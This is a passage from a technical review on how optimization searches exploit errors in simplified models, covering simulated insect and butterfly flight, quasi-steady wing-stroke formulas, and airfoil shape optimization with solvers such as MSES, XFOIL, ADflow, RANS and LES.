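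The same limits make the realistic strokes weaker evidence that the modeled forces are accurate, because the controller started from a real stroke and was encouraged to stay near it. Vaxenburg and colleagues retrained the fly with altered values for the main lift and drag coefficients, and it still flew well when the coefficients were off by 20%. This shows that the controller is robust to moderate errors in the air model, but it also means that good tracking cannot show that the coefficients are right to within 20%.

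### Newer flyers

Other flight projects have since built on MuJoCo. *Co-Design of Aeroelastic Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to train flyers whose design and control change together, and cites the fruit fly as a precedent. *FlapSim* (He, 2026) builds a blade-element simulator for flapping robots on top of MuJoCo, along with simplified versions that run about 65 times faster.

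He's results show how errors can pass from one model to the next. Adding separate terms for added mass and wing rotation produced impossible average forces on the example robot, some pointing down or strongly sideways, so He left these terms out of the reference simulation. A rounding error also made that simulation run about 5% fast. The best simplified models include a clock correction that reproduces this error, and without it one model's agreement score fell from 0.96 to 0.89. As He notes, agreement with the simulator does not independently validate the models against physical measurements.

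The butterfly-like flyer in *A Butterfly-Inspired Agent Learns to Climb with Self-Generated Wingbeats* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) has much more freedom than the fruit fly. Its controller was given no recorded flights and no starting wingbeat. It sets how four wing angles change, within fixed bounds, and is rewarded for travelling forward and upward, with no reward term for energy. Changing the balance between forward and upward travel in the reward produced flights ranging from a shallow descent to an almost vertical climb.

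The air model is better than a fixed curve. A neural network, trained on forces from simulations of the full flow equations, predicts the coefficients of a quasi-steady formula from the wing's current motion. In 19 new cases, its typical errors were about 5 to 6% of the range of the forces. But the researchers prescribed the wing motions in those cases, while the learned strokes came from a search that could drift towards motions for which the model predicts overly favourable forces.

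Chen and colleagues checked for this by comparing the states the flyer visited with the training data, which covered 82% of them on average. But they compared only two variables at a time, and the network takes 13 inputs, so a state can match the data for every pair of variables and still be a combination the data doesn't contain. They also found that the flyer's speed and flapping relative to its weight fall within the range of real butterflies, but they say this does not establish full dynamical equivalence.

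The flight path is sensitive to fine details of the strokes. When Chen and colleagues replaced each wing motion with its closest sine wave, the angles still matched well, but the average error in the flight path was six times as large as with a four-wave approximation. The small differences in angle produced large differences in wing speed and acceleration, and so in force. An error in the force model could therefore change the whole flight. Chen and colleagues do not report replaying the learned strokes in the full flow simulation, which would show whether the butterfly still climbs.

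## Insect wing strokes optimized with steady-flow formulas

An insect's optimized hovering stroke is fairly easy to replay in a full flow simulation because the body stays in one place, the same wingbeat repeats, and about a dozen numbers describe the whole motion. Several researchers have used quasi-steady formulas to search for the best hovering stroke, and one group then tested its optimized stroke by solving the Navier–Stokes equations. The hovering formulas have a firmer basis than Shim and Kim's because the coefficients can come from measurements on model insect wings.

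### Three forces on a flapping strip

Most hovering insects sweep their wings back and forth in a nearly horizontal plane and flip them at each end, so that the same edge always leads. The usual model cuts the wing into strips and gives each strip three forces:

$$dF_{\text{trans}}=\tfrac12\rho\,C_L(\alpha)\,v^2c\,dr,\qquad dF_{\text{rot}}=\rho\,C_{\text{rot}}\,v\,\omega\,c^2dr,\qquad dF_{\text{add}}=\tfrac{\pi}{4}\rho\,c^2a_n\,dr.$$

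Here $c$ is the strip's chord, $dr$ its width, $v$ its speed, $\alpha$ its angle of attack, $\omega$ the rate at which it flips, and $a_n$ its acceleration perpendicular to its surface. The first term is the steady lift, with a matching term for drag. The rotational term is the extra force on a wing that turns while it moves. It adds lift if the wing flips just before it reverses direction and subtracts lift if it flips just after. The last term is the added-mass force.

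All three matter for a small insect. The table uses round numbers for a fruit fly: 200 beats per second, a chord of 0.8 millimetres and a strip 0.1 millimetres wide.

| Force | Moment in the stroke | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Translation (lift at 45°) | Middle of the stroke, at 2 m/s | 0.35 µN |
| Rotation | During the flip, at 1 m/s, turning 90° in 1 ms | 0.19 µN |
| Added mass | At reversal, accelerating at 2,500 m/s² | 0.15 µN |

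In *Wing rotation and the aerodynamic basis of insect flight*, Dickinson, Lehmann and Sane (1999) measured the coefficients for translation on a robotic fly. Its 25-centimetre wings flapped in mineral oil about once every seven seconds. The Reynolds number of a flapping wing is proportional to $fL^2/\nu$, where $f$ is the wingbeat frequency and $L$ the wing length. This quantity is about 80 for both the robot and a real fruit fly, so the robot's large, slow wings produce nearly the same flow pattern as the fly's, but with forces big enough to measure.

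The researchers swept a wing steadily at a series of fixed angles and fitted curves to the results. With angles in degrees,

$$C_L=0.225+1.58\sin(2.13\alpha-7.2),\qquad C_D=1.92-1.55\cos(2.04\alpha-9.82).$$

The lift coefficient peaks at about 1.8 near a 45° angle of attack, far beyond the angle at which an aircraft wing stalls. Drag is nearly as large as lift there, so minimizing power tends to favor a shallower angle.

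Sane and Dickinson (2002), in *The aerodynamic effects of wing rotation and a revised quasi-steady model of flapping flight*, measured the rotational term separately by turning a steadily moving wing at a constant rate and subtracting the force expected from translation alone. Theory for a frictionless fluid gives $C_{\text{rot}}=\pi(\tfrac34-x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the distance of the turning axis behind the front edge, as a fraction of the chord. The measured coefficient varied with the axis position as predicted, but it also varied with the speed of the flip, which the theory does not include. Their model with all three terms matched the forces during several kinds of stroke more accurately than the translational term alone.

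### What the coefficients conceal

An insect wing can work at 45° because air separates at its front edge and rolls up into a leading-edge vortex above the wing, where the vortex's low pressure adds lift. The vortex can stay attached throughout the stroke on a wing that sweeps around its base, but on a wing moving in a straight line it grows and then breaks away, and lift falls. The robotic wing had this vortex during the measurements, so $C_L$ includes its steady effect. The formula leaves out how the vortex grows after each reversal and when it breaks away.

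Stroke length therefore matters. The fruit-fly strip in the table travels about four chord lengths between reversals. If a search divided the amplitude by four and multiplied the frequency by four, the strip would move at the same speeds, so the formula would give the same average lift from translation. But the strip would travel only one chord length before turning back into its own wake. The robotic fish's flutter may have exploited the same weakness.

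Dickinson and colleagues demonstrated the wake's effect by stopping the robotic wing after a stroke. The wing continued to produce force for a while because the air it had set in motion was still flowing past it. The quasi-steady model leaves out this force, since all three of its terms are zero for a stationary wing. In normal flapping, the wing meets this moving air just after it reverses, an effect called wake capture. Sane and Dickinson estimated the size of this effect by subtracting their three-term model's prediction from the measured force, so their estimate also includes any other errors in the model.

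The two wings can also affect each other. Some insects clap their wings together at the end of a stroke and fling them apart, which draws air into the gap and builds up lift quickly. Weis-Fogh described this mechanism in 1973. A model that computes the force on one wing and doubles it leaves out this effect. Treating strips of the wing as independent also leaves out the flow of air from base to tip and the vortex at the tip. Even if the total lift is correct, its average position along the wing may be wrong, which would make the torque the muscles must supply wrong too.

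Several of these omissions can make a good stroke score too low, so a search is likely to overlook strokes that use the wake well, as happened with the triangle and jet swimmers under the drag model. But the wake can also reduce lift, and a model that leaves this out will score some strokes too high.

### Searching for the cheapest hover

Berman and Wang (2007), in *Energy-minimizing kinematics in hovering insect flight*, looked for the wing motion that uses the least power while producing enough average lift to hold the insect's height. They ran the search for a fruit fly, a bumblebee and a hawkmoth, whose masses span about three orders of magnitude. Each wing was a rigid plate with three angles, which varied over time as

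$$\phi=\phi_m\frac{\arcsin(K\sin2\pi ft)}{\arcsin K},\qquad \eta=\eta_0+\eta_m\frac{\tanh[C_\eta\sin(2\pi ft+\Phi_\eta)]}{\tanh C_\eta},\qquad \theta=\theta_0+\theta_m\cos(2\pi Nft+\Phi_\theta).$$

The angle $\phi$ sweeps the wing back and forth. It follows a sine wave when $K$ is near 0 and a triangular wave, with almost constant speed, when $K$ is near 1. The angle $\eta$ flips the wing, smoothly for a small $C_\eta$ and abruptly for a large one, and $\Phi_\eta$ sets whether the flip comes early or late. The angle $\theta$ raises and lowers the wing, and when $N=2$ the wingtip can trace a figure of eight. The search has eleven parameters, including the frequency $f$.

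Berman and Wang's force formulas came from a model of thin plates falling through a fluid. They contain the same kinds of terms as the robotic-fly model, with lift from translation proportional to $\sin2\alpha$. The formulas are fast enough for the many trials a search needs. The optimizer combined a genetic algorithm, which explores widely, with a gradient method, which refines the best candidates.

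The best strokes resembled observed ones both in general form and in numerical values. For all three insects, the same edge of the wing led throughout the stroke, as it does in nearly all real insects. Air forces helped turn the wing over at each reversal, much as they turn a falling leaf, so the muscles had less work to do.

A scaling argument shows how the search could still leave the range of real strokes. At a fixed angle of attack, average lift goes as $(f\phi_m)^2$ and the power spent against drag as $(f\phi_m)^3$. A wide, slow stroke and a narrow, fast one with the same $f\phi_m$ therefore score equally on lift and drag power. If the score also includes the work of accelerating the wing itself, the wide stroke scores better because it needs fewer reversals per second. That saving is real, but a very wide stroke brings the wings close enough to affect each other, which the model ignores.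 Berman's (2009) thesis, *Optimization, Control, and Flies*, reports a further set of optimal strokes with the amplitude constrained.

Berman also compared the quasi-steady model with flow simulations before searching for optimal strokes. This supports using the model for the strokes tested, but an optimizer may choose strokes unlike them. The resemblance between the optimal and observed strokes gives some reassurance, but only if insects hover with close to the minimum power, because otherwise even a perfect model would produce strokes unlike theirs.

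*Reduced-Order Modeling and Optimization of a Flapping-Wing Flight System* relies even more heavily on that assumption. It models a hawkmoth's thorax, wing hinge and wing, and uses a genetic algorithm to tune uncertain parameters to minimize hovering power. Performance improved when the drive excited more than one of the system's natural modes of vibration, which produced favourable wing motions. This tuning could make the simulated moth more efficient than any real one, because the algorithm can pick the most favourable value for each unmeasured property.

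### Checking the winner in a simulated flow

The most direct test of a selected stroke comes from Zheng, Hedrick and Mittal (2013), in *A multi-fidelity modelling approach for evaluation and optimization of wing stroke aerodynamics*. They studied a hovering hawkmoth using a Navier–Stokes solver and a blade-element model, which needs less computation. They validated the solver against experiments, then used its results to calibrate the blade-element model. By comparing the two, they assessed the blade-element model's predictions and identified flow features it lacked.

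Next, they used the blade-element model to estimate lift and power consumption for a large range of wing motions, then ran the best stroke in the Navier–Stokes solver. They kept the search within the moth's natural flapping amplitude and frequency, but still concluded that it was relatively easy to find a stroke with better aerodynamic performance than the moth's own. The best stroke was close to what biologists call normal hover, in which the wings sweep back and forth in a roughly horizontal plane.

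This is good evidence that the gain is real. The constraints probably helped, since they stopped the search from choosing a very short, fast stroke or a very wide one.

An optimized stroke can be a real improvement even when the two models disagree more about it than about the animal's own stroke. If, for illustration, a blade-element model overstated the lift per watt of the animal's stroke by 5% and that of the optimized stroke by 15%, a predicted gain of 30% would be a real gain of about 19%. The optimized stroke would still be better, but the search would have selected it partly for the model's error. Measuring this effect requires scoring both strokes with both models, and checking whether the models rank strokes the same way in general requires scoring a sample of ordinary strokes too.

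The ranking may not always be reliable. In *Influence of wing kinematics on aerodynamic performance in hovering insect flight*, Bos, Lentink and colleagues (2008) compared a simple harmonic stroke, a stroke used on the robotic fly and two more realistic fruit-fly strokes. They adjusted the strokes until a quasi-steady model gave all four the same average lift, then ran them in a two-dimensional Navier–Stokes simulation. The realistic strokes produced significantly different forces from the simplified ones, even though the quasi-steady model's average lift gave no basis for choosing among the four.

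The two-dimensional simulation is also an imperfect reference because it leaves out flow along the span, which helps keep the leading-edge vortex attached to a real wing. The simulated vortex may therefore break away too early, and the differences between strokes could be larger or smaller in three dimensions.

### A flat optimum

In *Wing Kinematics in a Hovering Dronefly Minimize Power Expenditure*, Wu and Sun (2014) varied the stroke of a hovering dronefly in Navier–Stokes simulations. They kept only combinations that balanced the fly's weight and produced no net horizontal force or pitching moment. This condition is stricter than requiring enough average lift, which would also allow a stroke that tips the insect over. Power changed little around the fly's own stroke, so two models that both predict power almost correctly can still give different optimal strokes.

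Near such an optimum, a small error in the model can move the selected stroke a long way. Let $x$ be one parameter of the stroke and $x_R$ its best value in the reference model. If the reference power is $P_R$ and the working model adds an error with constant slope $\varepsilon$, then

$$P_R=P_{\min}+\tfrac12h(x-x_R)^2,\qquad P_W=P_R+\varepsilon(x-x_R).$$

The search ends at $x=x_R-\varepsilon/h$. There the working model predicts a saving of $\varepsilon^2/2h$ compared with the true optimum, but the reference gives an equal loss.

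For example, suppose power rises by 1% when the wing's angle is 5° from its best value. An error of 0.4% per degree in the predicted power would then move the selected angle by 5°. Predicted power would fall by 1%, but real power would rise by 1%. If power instead rose by 10% over the same 5°, that error would move the angle by only half a degree and raise real power by 0.1%. The largest shifts therefore occur in the parameters that affect power least, although the increase in power stays small as long as this approximation holds.

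Berman's thesis examines this landscape for a fruit fly. He calculated how steeply power rises in different directions from an optimum, mapped other local optima, and compared the steepness with the natural variation in recorded wing motions. The idea is that flies may vary more in the directions where variation adds little power. In those flat directions, a large mismatch between an optimized stroke and a real one may mean very little, and a close match could be luck.

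### Letting the flow choose the stroke

Optimizing a wing stroke with flow simulations avoids the errors of a force formula. In *Efficiency of flapping flight*, Pesavento and Wang used two-dimensional Navier–Stokes simulations at a Reynolds number of about 100 to minimize the average power needed to support a fruit fly's weight. They found that carefully designed flapping could use less power than a wing moving steadily at a fixed angle. A quasi-steady model could not test this fairly, because it leaves out the unsteady flow that may give flapping its advantage.

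Newer methods need fewer simulations. *Optimal 2D Flapping Maneuvers for Efficient Hovering*, presented in 2025 by Xuanhong An of Kent State University, optimizes a flat plate's motion directly in a simulated flow. It uses an adjoint method, which runs backwards through the simulation to calculate how the score would change with every parameter at once. It considers motions more complex than simple sine waves and compares the best strokes for different body weights. This search can use the wake, although the simulated wake is only two-dimensional.

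With reinforcement learning, the wing stroke doesn't have to follow a fixed wave. Chen and colleagues, whose butterfly learned to climb, cite earlier work in which a two-dimensional wing learned non-repeating strokes from feedback about the flow. They also object to studies that prescribe the wing motion, because when a flying animal's speed changes, the forces on its wings change, and so does its next stroke. A stroke that is optimal for a body held still might therefore work poorly once the body bobs up and down.

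A physical wing can supply the data instead. *A Deep Inverse-Mapping Model for a Flapping Robotic Wing* (2025) describes a neural network trained on recordings of a robotic wing's motion and the forces it produced. Given a desired force over time, the network predicts the wing motion needed to produce it. Because the forces were measured in real air, they include the effects of wake capture and the leading-edge vortex for the strokes the robot performed. For other strokes, the network's predictions are as uncertain as a fitted formula's, but running the predicted motion on the robot would reveal any error.

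### How far a fitted formula can be trusted

Defenders of quasi-steady models can reply that these problems arise only in badly fitted ones. For strokes close to those used for fitting, a few well-chosen coefficients can account for much of the wake's effect with very little computation. *Optimization-based study on the aerodynamic performance of flapping wings* supports this view. Its model uses coefficients fitted by least squares to Navier–Stokes simulations, so they reflect the particular wing's shape. For a hovering hawkmoth, the model was more accurate than a conventional blade-element model.

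The defence is sound for strokes that resemble the fitted ones, and the hawkmoth search of Zheng and colleagues shows that these can include useful improvements. But the coefficients include the wake's effect only as it was in the fitted stroke. Suppose the wake reduces average lift by 10% in that stroke. Fitting lowers the lift coefficient by 10%, and the model then matches the average lift exactly. If the wake reduces lift by 25% in another stroke, the model still subtracts 10%, so it overstates the lift by 20%. An optimizer that maximizes lift will tend to move towards such strokes.

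Coefficients measured for one species are also applied to others. Aiello, Sikandar and colleagues (2024) calculated forces for several moth species by dividing each wing into 200 strips. They used each species' own wing shape and average motion, but took the lift and drag coefficients from scaled hawkmoth wings. This is reasonable for comparing similar moths. A search over wing shapes would depend much more on the coefficients being accurate, because it could select a shape for which they overestimate lift or underestimate drag.

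The shorter the formula, the more motions it treats as equivalent. The flapping-robot simulator by He includes a model that averages thrust over a whole wingbeat:

$$\bar F=k_Lf^2\left(\frac{\Phi}{\Phi_0}\right)^{p},$$

where $\Phi$ is the stroke amplitude, $\Phi_0$ a reference amplitude and the fitted exponent $p$ about 2.5. Strip formulas with constant coefficients give an exponent of 2. The two agree at the reference amplitude but differ by 14% when the amplitude is 30% larger. The averaged model also leaves out wind, any delay after a change in frequency, and variations in motion within the beat. It gives the same thrust to every stroke with the same frequency and amplitude, so it cannot help a search decide when the wing should flip.

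A search can combine fast and slow models instead of relying on one fit throughout. *Multi-fidelity Kinematic Parameter Optimization of Flapping Airfoil* combines many fast, coarse flow simulations with a few slower, finer ones in a statistical model, which the search uses to find promising strokes. Even the coarse simulations solve for the flow, so they include a wake. Researchers using a quasi-steady formula as the fast model could get some of the same protection against model errors by simulating the flow around the best stroke from each search, refitting the coefficients there and searching again until the best stroke stops changing.

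## Airfoils optimized against flow solvers

An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing. Engineers have optimized airfoils by computer since the 1970s, usually with programs that calculate the flow around each candidate instead of reading its lift and drag from a fitted curve. These programs still simplify some of the physics, and they score a shape only at the speeds and angles chosen for the test. Either limit can give the winning shape a better score than its real performance justifies.

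### One bump for each tested condition

Mark Drela of MIT designed the DAE-11 airfoil in 1987 for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (1998), he tried to improve it with a search. His flow code, MSES, treats the air far from the surface as frictionless, solves separate equations for the thin boundary layer next to the surface, and makes the two solutions agree. It can also calculate how drag responds to hundreds of shape parameters with very little extra computation.

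The search moved each side of the airfoil in or out by a sum of sine waves:

$$\Delta n(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{G_k}{k}\,\sin\!\left(\frac{k\pi s}{s_{\text{side}}}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the distance along one side, $s_{\text{side}}$ is that side's full length, and the search chooses the amplitudes $G_k$. More waves allow finer features. For example, each crest of the twentieth wave is a twentieth of the side long.

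Drela first asked for the least drag at a fixed lift, with no limits on the shape, and got a very thin airfoil that no one could build. He then fixed the thickness at two places, the angles of the leading and trailing edges, and the pitching moment, which is the airfoil's tendency to rotate nose-down. With 40 free parameters and a lift coefficient of 1.25, drag fell by 13%. (The drag coefficients printed in his text, 0.0994 and 0.0836, would mean a 16% cut and are about ten times larger than those in his graph, so the stated percentage is the safer figure.)

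Drela calculated the drag at other lift values and found an improvement only in a tiny range around 1.25. Each increase in the number of shape parameters narrowed that range further. He considered the optimized airfoils worse than the original for practical use.

The cause was a small bump that the search had added to the surface. Near the front of a slow wing, the boundary layer is laminar, meaning the air moves in smooth layers. Laminar flow causes little friction but separates easily where the pressure rises. The separated layer passes over a pocket of slow air, called a laminar separation bubble, then becomes turbulent and mixes with the air below until it reattaches. This mixing adds drag. The bump filled the pocket and just touched the separated layer where it turned turbulent, so the layer could reattach with less mixing.

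The bubble moves when the lift changes, but the bump is fixed. At lower lift, the boundary layer is still laminar when it reaches the bump and separates there, forming an even bigger bubble. At higher lift, the layer turns turbulent well ahead of the bump. Friction then rises quickly, the layer thickens and the wing soon stalls.

Drela next minimized a weighted average of the drag at two lift coefficients, 1.0 and 1.5. The search produced two bumps, one for each bubble position, and drag was still too high between the two lift coefficients. With six lift coefficients from 0.8 to 1.6, it produced six bumps. The peaks in drag between the tested values were much smaller, and the airfoil was slightly better than the DAE-11 over the lower part of the lift range. Drela wrote that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen this "rather silly" solution.

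Drela blamed the problem statement, because the search had correctly solved the problem he gave it. By his account, the 13% gain is real, but only at the tested condition. He did not test the bumpy airfoils in a wind tunnel or with a second flow code, so the gain depends on MSES predicting the bubble's position accurately. The comparison across lift values shows that the gain is narrow but doesn't establish whether it exists in real air.

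### A shock removed at one speed

The same thing happened with the RAE-2822, an airfoil for jet aircraft. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it can exceed the speed of sound even when the aircraft doesn't. That air often slows abruptly through a shock wave, which adds drag. The shock's strength and position depend on the Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound.

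Drela minimized an airfoil's drag at Mach 0.74 and a lift coefficient of 0.733. His first run fixed the thickness at only one point and cut drag by 40%, but it thinned the part of the wing that must hold the main structure. He replaced that constraint with a limit on the average strain when the wing bends. With this limit, the optimization cut the drag coefficient from 0.0178 to 0.0112 (37%) and eliminated the shock.

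Most of the benefit occurred near Mach 0.74. At that speed, a slight bump near the middle of the upper surface slowed the air gradually, which removed the shock. At lower Mach numbers, the flattened surface ahead of the bump produced a strong shock and more drag than the original airfoil. Above Mach 0.74, the air accelerated past the bump into another strong shock.

| Airfoil | Conditions in the score | Bumps | Performance elsewhere |
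|---|---|---|---|
| DAE-11 | Lift coefficient 1.25 | 1 | Much worse outside a tiny range |
| DAE-11 | Lift coefficients 1.0 and 1.5 | 2 | Worse between the two |
| DAE-11 | Six lift coefficients, 0.8 to 1.6 | 6 | Small peaks in drag, slight gain at lower lift |
| RAE-2822 | Mach 0.74 | 1 | Worse at lower speeds, rapid drag rise above |
| RAE-2822 | Mach 0.68 and 0.74 | 2 | No gain above 0.74 |
| RAE-2822 | Mach 0.68, 0.71, 0.74 and 0.76 | 4 | Attractive gain overall |

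The four-point RAE-2822 still had a hollow on its underside and a very thin trailing edge, which might be impractical to build. Drela found that each new problem of this kind led to another constraint and another run. He concluded that engineers using optimization were still working by trial and error, but were now adjusting the problem statement instead of the shape.

### How many conditions are enough?

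Drela suspected that the number of tested conditions had to grow with the number of shape parameters. Li, Huyse and Padula (2001), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, proved a version of this. Let $f(D,M_i)$ be the drag of shape $D$ at Mach number $M_i$, let $w_i$ be the weight given to that Mach number, and suppose there are $r$ tested Mach numbers and $m$ shape parameters. At the best shape, the weighted slopes cancel:

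$$\sum_{i=1}^{r}w_i\,\nabla f(D,M_i)=0.$$

The $r$ slopes therefore cover at most $r-1$ independent directions. If $r$ is no larger than $m$, the shape can be changed in at least one direction at right angles to all of them. A small change of size $t$ in that direction alters drag at the tested Mach numbers only in proportion to $t^2$, but it can alter drag at an untested one in proportion to $t$. For $t=0.01$, a designer might reduce drag between the tested speeds by something of order 0.01 and increase it at the tested speeds by only about 0.0001. The search won't make that change, because the score doesn't include the untested speeds.

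Ruling this out for a shape with $m$ parameters requires testing at least $m+1$ conditions. Drela's run tested six conditions with about 90 shape parameters, so it left at least 85 such directions. Testing 91 conditions would have taken about fifteen times as much computation per step.

The proof does not quantify the drag penalty, which was small in Li and colleagues' own experiment. They began with the NACA 0012, a simple symmetrical airfoil, and minimized drag between Mach 0.7 and 0.8 by adjusting 20 shape parameters. They compared three methods, each using four Mach numbers at a time. The first kept the Mach numbers fixed. The second shifted them randomly at every step, so that a bump suited to one speed soon lost its advantage. The third, their own "profile" method, used the smallest change in shape that would cut drag by about the same percentage at all four.

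| Method | Smallest drag cut in the range | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed Mach numbers | 46.2% | 81.1% | 89.4% |
| Four randomly shifted Mach numbers | 49.6% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Profile method, four Mach numbers | 1.4% | 69.7% | 82.7% |

The fixed method produced dips in drag at its four Mach numbers, as Drela's runs had. Its airfoil still had less drag than the profile method's across the whole range, so an uneven drag curve is not a fault in itself. The profile method improved smoothly and steadily, but it stopped when it could no longer find a small change that helped at every tested speed. Random shifting did best here and needed no extra conditions at each step.

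The drag reductions are so large because the flow solver treated the air as frictionless. In a two-dimensional flow without friction, nearly all the drag comes from shocks, so weakening the shock removes most of it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their airfoils may be somewhat unrealistic for this reason.

Testing a few more conditions has also worked on a full wing in a solver that includes friction. *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark* (Lyu, Kenway and Martins, 2015) adjusted 720 shape parameters on NASA's standard airliner wing. Optimizing at a single cruise condition, Mach 0.85, cut drag by 8.5%, from 199.7 to 182.8 counts (one count is 0.0001 of drag coefficient). But it gave the outer wing an unrealistically sharp leading edge, which tends to make the flow separate at conditions other than cruise.

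They then averaged the drag over five conditions: cruise, slightly higher and lower speed, and 10% more and less lift. The new wing had about two counts more drag at cruise and a weak shock at every condition, but it performed significantly better away from cruise and had a blunter leading edge. This improvement took only five conditions for 720 parameters, far fewer than the proof requires. The proof is about whether any further gain remains between the tested conditions, but an airline needs only a wing that performs well across them.

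The optimization also needed a constraint on thickness. The search could thin any part of the wing to a quarter of its original thickness, and it reduced the tip to 3.3% of the chord. Such a wing would need a much heavier structure, but the drag score did not account for the added weight. Forbidding any thinning raised drag by five counts.

### Errors in the solver itself

More test conditions can't correct a solver that leaves out the relevant physics. Lyu and colleagues saw this in their earlier work with frictionless flow. The optimized shapes tended to have a steep rise in pressure just ahead of the trailing edge. Frictionless air can follow the surface through such a rise, but a real boundary layer would separate. The group therefore switched to the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes equations (RANS), which include friction and model the average effect of turbulent fluctuations.

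Adler, Gray and Martins (2022), in *To CFD or Not to CFD?*, ran more than 500 optimizations with two widely used programs to measure how much the choice of solver matters. Drela's XFOIL, which later supplied the training data for the neural network NeuralFoil, calculates a frictionless outer flow and a boundary layer. It predicts where the boundary layer changes from laminar to turbulent (transition) but can't represent shocks. ADflow solves the RANS equations and captures shocks, but in this study it treated the boundary layer as turbulent from the leading edge back.

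Each search varied eight shape coefficients and the angle of attack to minimize drag at a lift coefficient of 0.5. The airfoil had to keep at least 85% of the NACA 0012's cross-sectional area and leading-edge radius. Adler and colleagues deliberately tested one condition at a time, which makes the airfoils poor designs for real aircraft but the solver's effect easier to isolate.

The first optimizations covered Reynolds numbers from 400,000 to 100 million at Mach 0.3, where shocks play no part. XFOIL calculated 20 to 25 counts less drag for the airfoils optimized with XFOIL than for those optimized with ADflow. On the XFOIL designs, the pressure kept falling along much of the surface, which keeps the boundary layer laminar and reduces friction. ADflow modeled the boundary layer as turbulent whatever the shape, so its optimization could not reduce drag this way.

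A third set of runs confirmed the explanation. When the researchers forced XFOIL's boundary layer to be turbulent from the leading edge, the resulting airfoils resembled ADflow's in both shape and drag at most Reynolds numbers. Transition therefore accounts for most of the difference, even though the programs differ in many other ways. But XFOIL calculated the 20 to 25 counts for its own designs. The researchers could not check them with ADflow, which had no transition model, so the saving is real only if XFOIL predicts transition accurately for these shapes.

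At high Reynolds numbers, where the boundary layer is harder to keep laminar, the search moved the thickest part of the airfoil backwards and made it so thick that the minimum-area constraint no longer had any effect. Adler and colleagues judged the designs above a Reynolds number of 10 million impractical because they expected the flow to separate behind the thickest part and create drag that XFOIL would miss. The search seems to have exploited XFOIL by pushing the shape towards conditions where the model is weakest, but this is unconfirmed because the researchers ran the designs from this set only in XFOIL.

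They ran designs in both solvers at Mach numbers from 0.1 to 0.8 and a Reynolds number of 10 million. The airfoils optimized with XFOIL performed well in ADflow up to Mach 0.65. Above that, strong shocks formed on them and their drag rose rapidly. At Mach 0.8 they had more than four times the drag of the airfoils optimized with ADflow, which remained free of shocks. XFOIL adjusts its pressures for the compression of the air, but the adjustment can't produce a shock, so optimizing with it produced similar shapes at every Mach number.

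The working model clearly failed, but this may not be an exploit in the strict sense, because the search seems not to have accounted for shocks rather than to have favored shapes that cause them. An ordinary airfoil such as the NACA 0012 would also have a strong shock at Mach 0.8, so XFOIL would probably badly underestimate its drag too. Adler and colleagues do not report the unoptimized airfoil's drag in the two solvers, so it is unclear whether the search widened the gap between them.

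XFOIL's designs remain reliable at Mach numbers up to about 0.65 and Reynolds numbers up to about 10 million. On a swept wing, air flowing along the span can trigger transition to turbulence by a mechanism that XFOIL doesn't include, especially under the steadily falling pressure that its designs rely on.

A numerical error in XFOIL also misled the search. XFOIL divides the surface into short panels, and the calculated drag dips slightly each time the transition point moves across one. These dips create false minima where a search can stop too early. Because of them, two searches that started from the same airfoil at angles of attack of 4° and 5° stopped at different shapes. The dips were smaller than one drag count, so they had little effect on the score. Using more panels made the dips closer together but did not remove them.

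### Adding transition and larger eddies

ADflow's lack of a transition model can also produce false gains. Cardoso and Marta (2025), in *Low Reynolds UAV Airfoil Adjoint-Based Optimization with SA-BCM Transition Model*, report preliminary studies of airfoils for small drones, whose wings can have laminar flow over much of their surface. Designs optimized as fully turbulent often lost their advantage when the researchers recalculated them with transition, and some performed worse. The abstract doesn't give the size of the false gains.

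Cardoso and Marta added a simple transition model to ADflow, and their first searches with it produced more efficient airfoils. Zani (2025), in *Implementation and Validation of a Transitional Model in ADflow for Aerodynamic Optimization*, added a different one. A third version, used for the airfoil dataset *UniFoil* (2025), calculates how small disturbances grow in the laminar layer and turns on the turbulence model only after the predicted transition point. ADflow therefore no longer has to assume fully turbulent flow, as it did in Adler and colleagues' study.

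Most of these searches also assume that the flow settles into a steady pattern, an assumption researchers can check afterwards. *Optimal airfoils in the intermediate Reynolds number range* (2026) used a steady solver to find the best camber, the curvature of the airfoil's centre line, for very small, slow wings. An unsteady simulation of the best shape at a Reynolds number of 3,000 found fluctuations of at most 0.2% of the average values. The steady solver was adequate in this case because the flow around the best airfoils stayed attached.

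The most accurate reference in this work is usually large-eddy simulation (LES), which calculates the larger turbulent eddies directly and models only the smallest. In *Physics-guided surrogate learning enables zero-shot control of turbulent wings* (2026), RANS underestimated a wing's total drag by about 10% compared with LES, with and without suction through the surface. But it correctly predicted whether suction would raise or lower each component of drag.

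A constant error is more harmful when it affects a constraint. In *Examining the Potential of High-Order Scale-Resolving Simulation*, Goinis, Satcunanathan and Bergmann (2025) optimized a blade section for a small jet engine at a Reynolds number of 150,000. The blade had to turn the air almost parallel to the engine's axis with as little pressure loss as possible. They used RANS with a transition model, adjusted 22 parameters, and scored each shape at three inflow angles.

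LES of four of the best blades showed that RANS had overestimated their pressure losses at the design point by 13 to 17%. This error was harmless by itself, since the losses were lower than predicted. But the RANS predictions of the outgoing air's direction were also wrong, by more than 2° in some cases, and all four blades violated the limits on that direction. The search had widened the spacing between blades to reduce losses until the predicted angle reached its limit, so even a modest error was enough to put the real angle past it.

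LES showed a similar shift in angle for the original blade, which this search had not selected, so by the gap test the fault was mostly an ordinary error that the search encountered. To correct it, Goinis and colleagues averaged the difference between RANS and LES at each inflow angle, moved the angle limits by that average (0.8° to 2.2°) and repeated the RANS search. In LES, a blade from the second search kept the large reduction in losses and met the angle limits, except for a miss of about 0.2° at one inflow angle.

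The correction required LES of only the original blade and four optimized ones, at the three inflow angles. Goinis and colleagues estimate that this kind of simulation takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as RANS, so using it for every candidate would have been impractical. They doubt that a constant shift will work for three-dimensional blades, where the error is likely to vary more between designs. In an earlier comparison, blades they optimized in MISES, a solver closely related to Drela's MSES, performed much worse in RANS than blades optimized in RANS from the start. They attribute this to the optimizer exploiting uncertainties in the simpler model.

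*Cost-effective multi-fidelity strategy for the optimization of high-Reynolds number turbine flows* (Matar, Cinnella and Gloerfelt, 2025) also combines RANS and LES, because RANS captures transition and shock interactions poorly and LES takes too much computation to use throughout.

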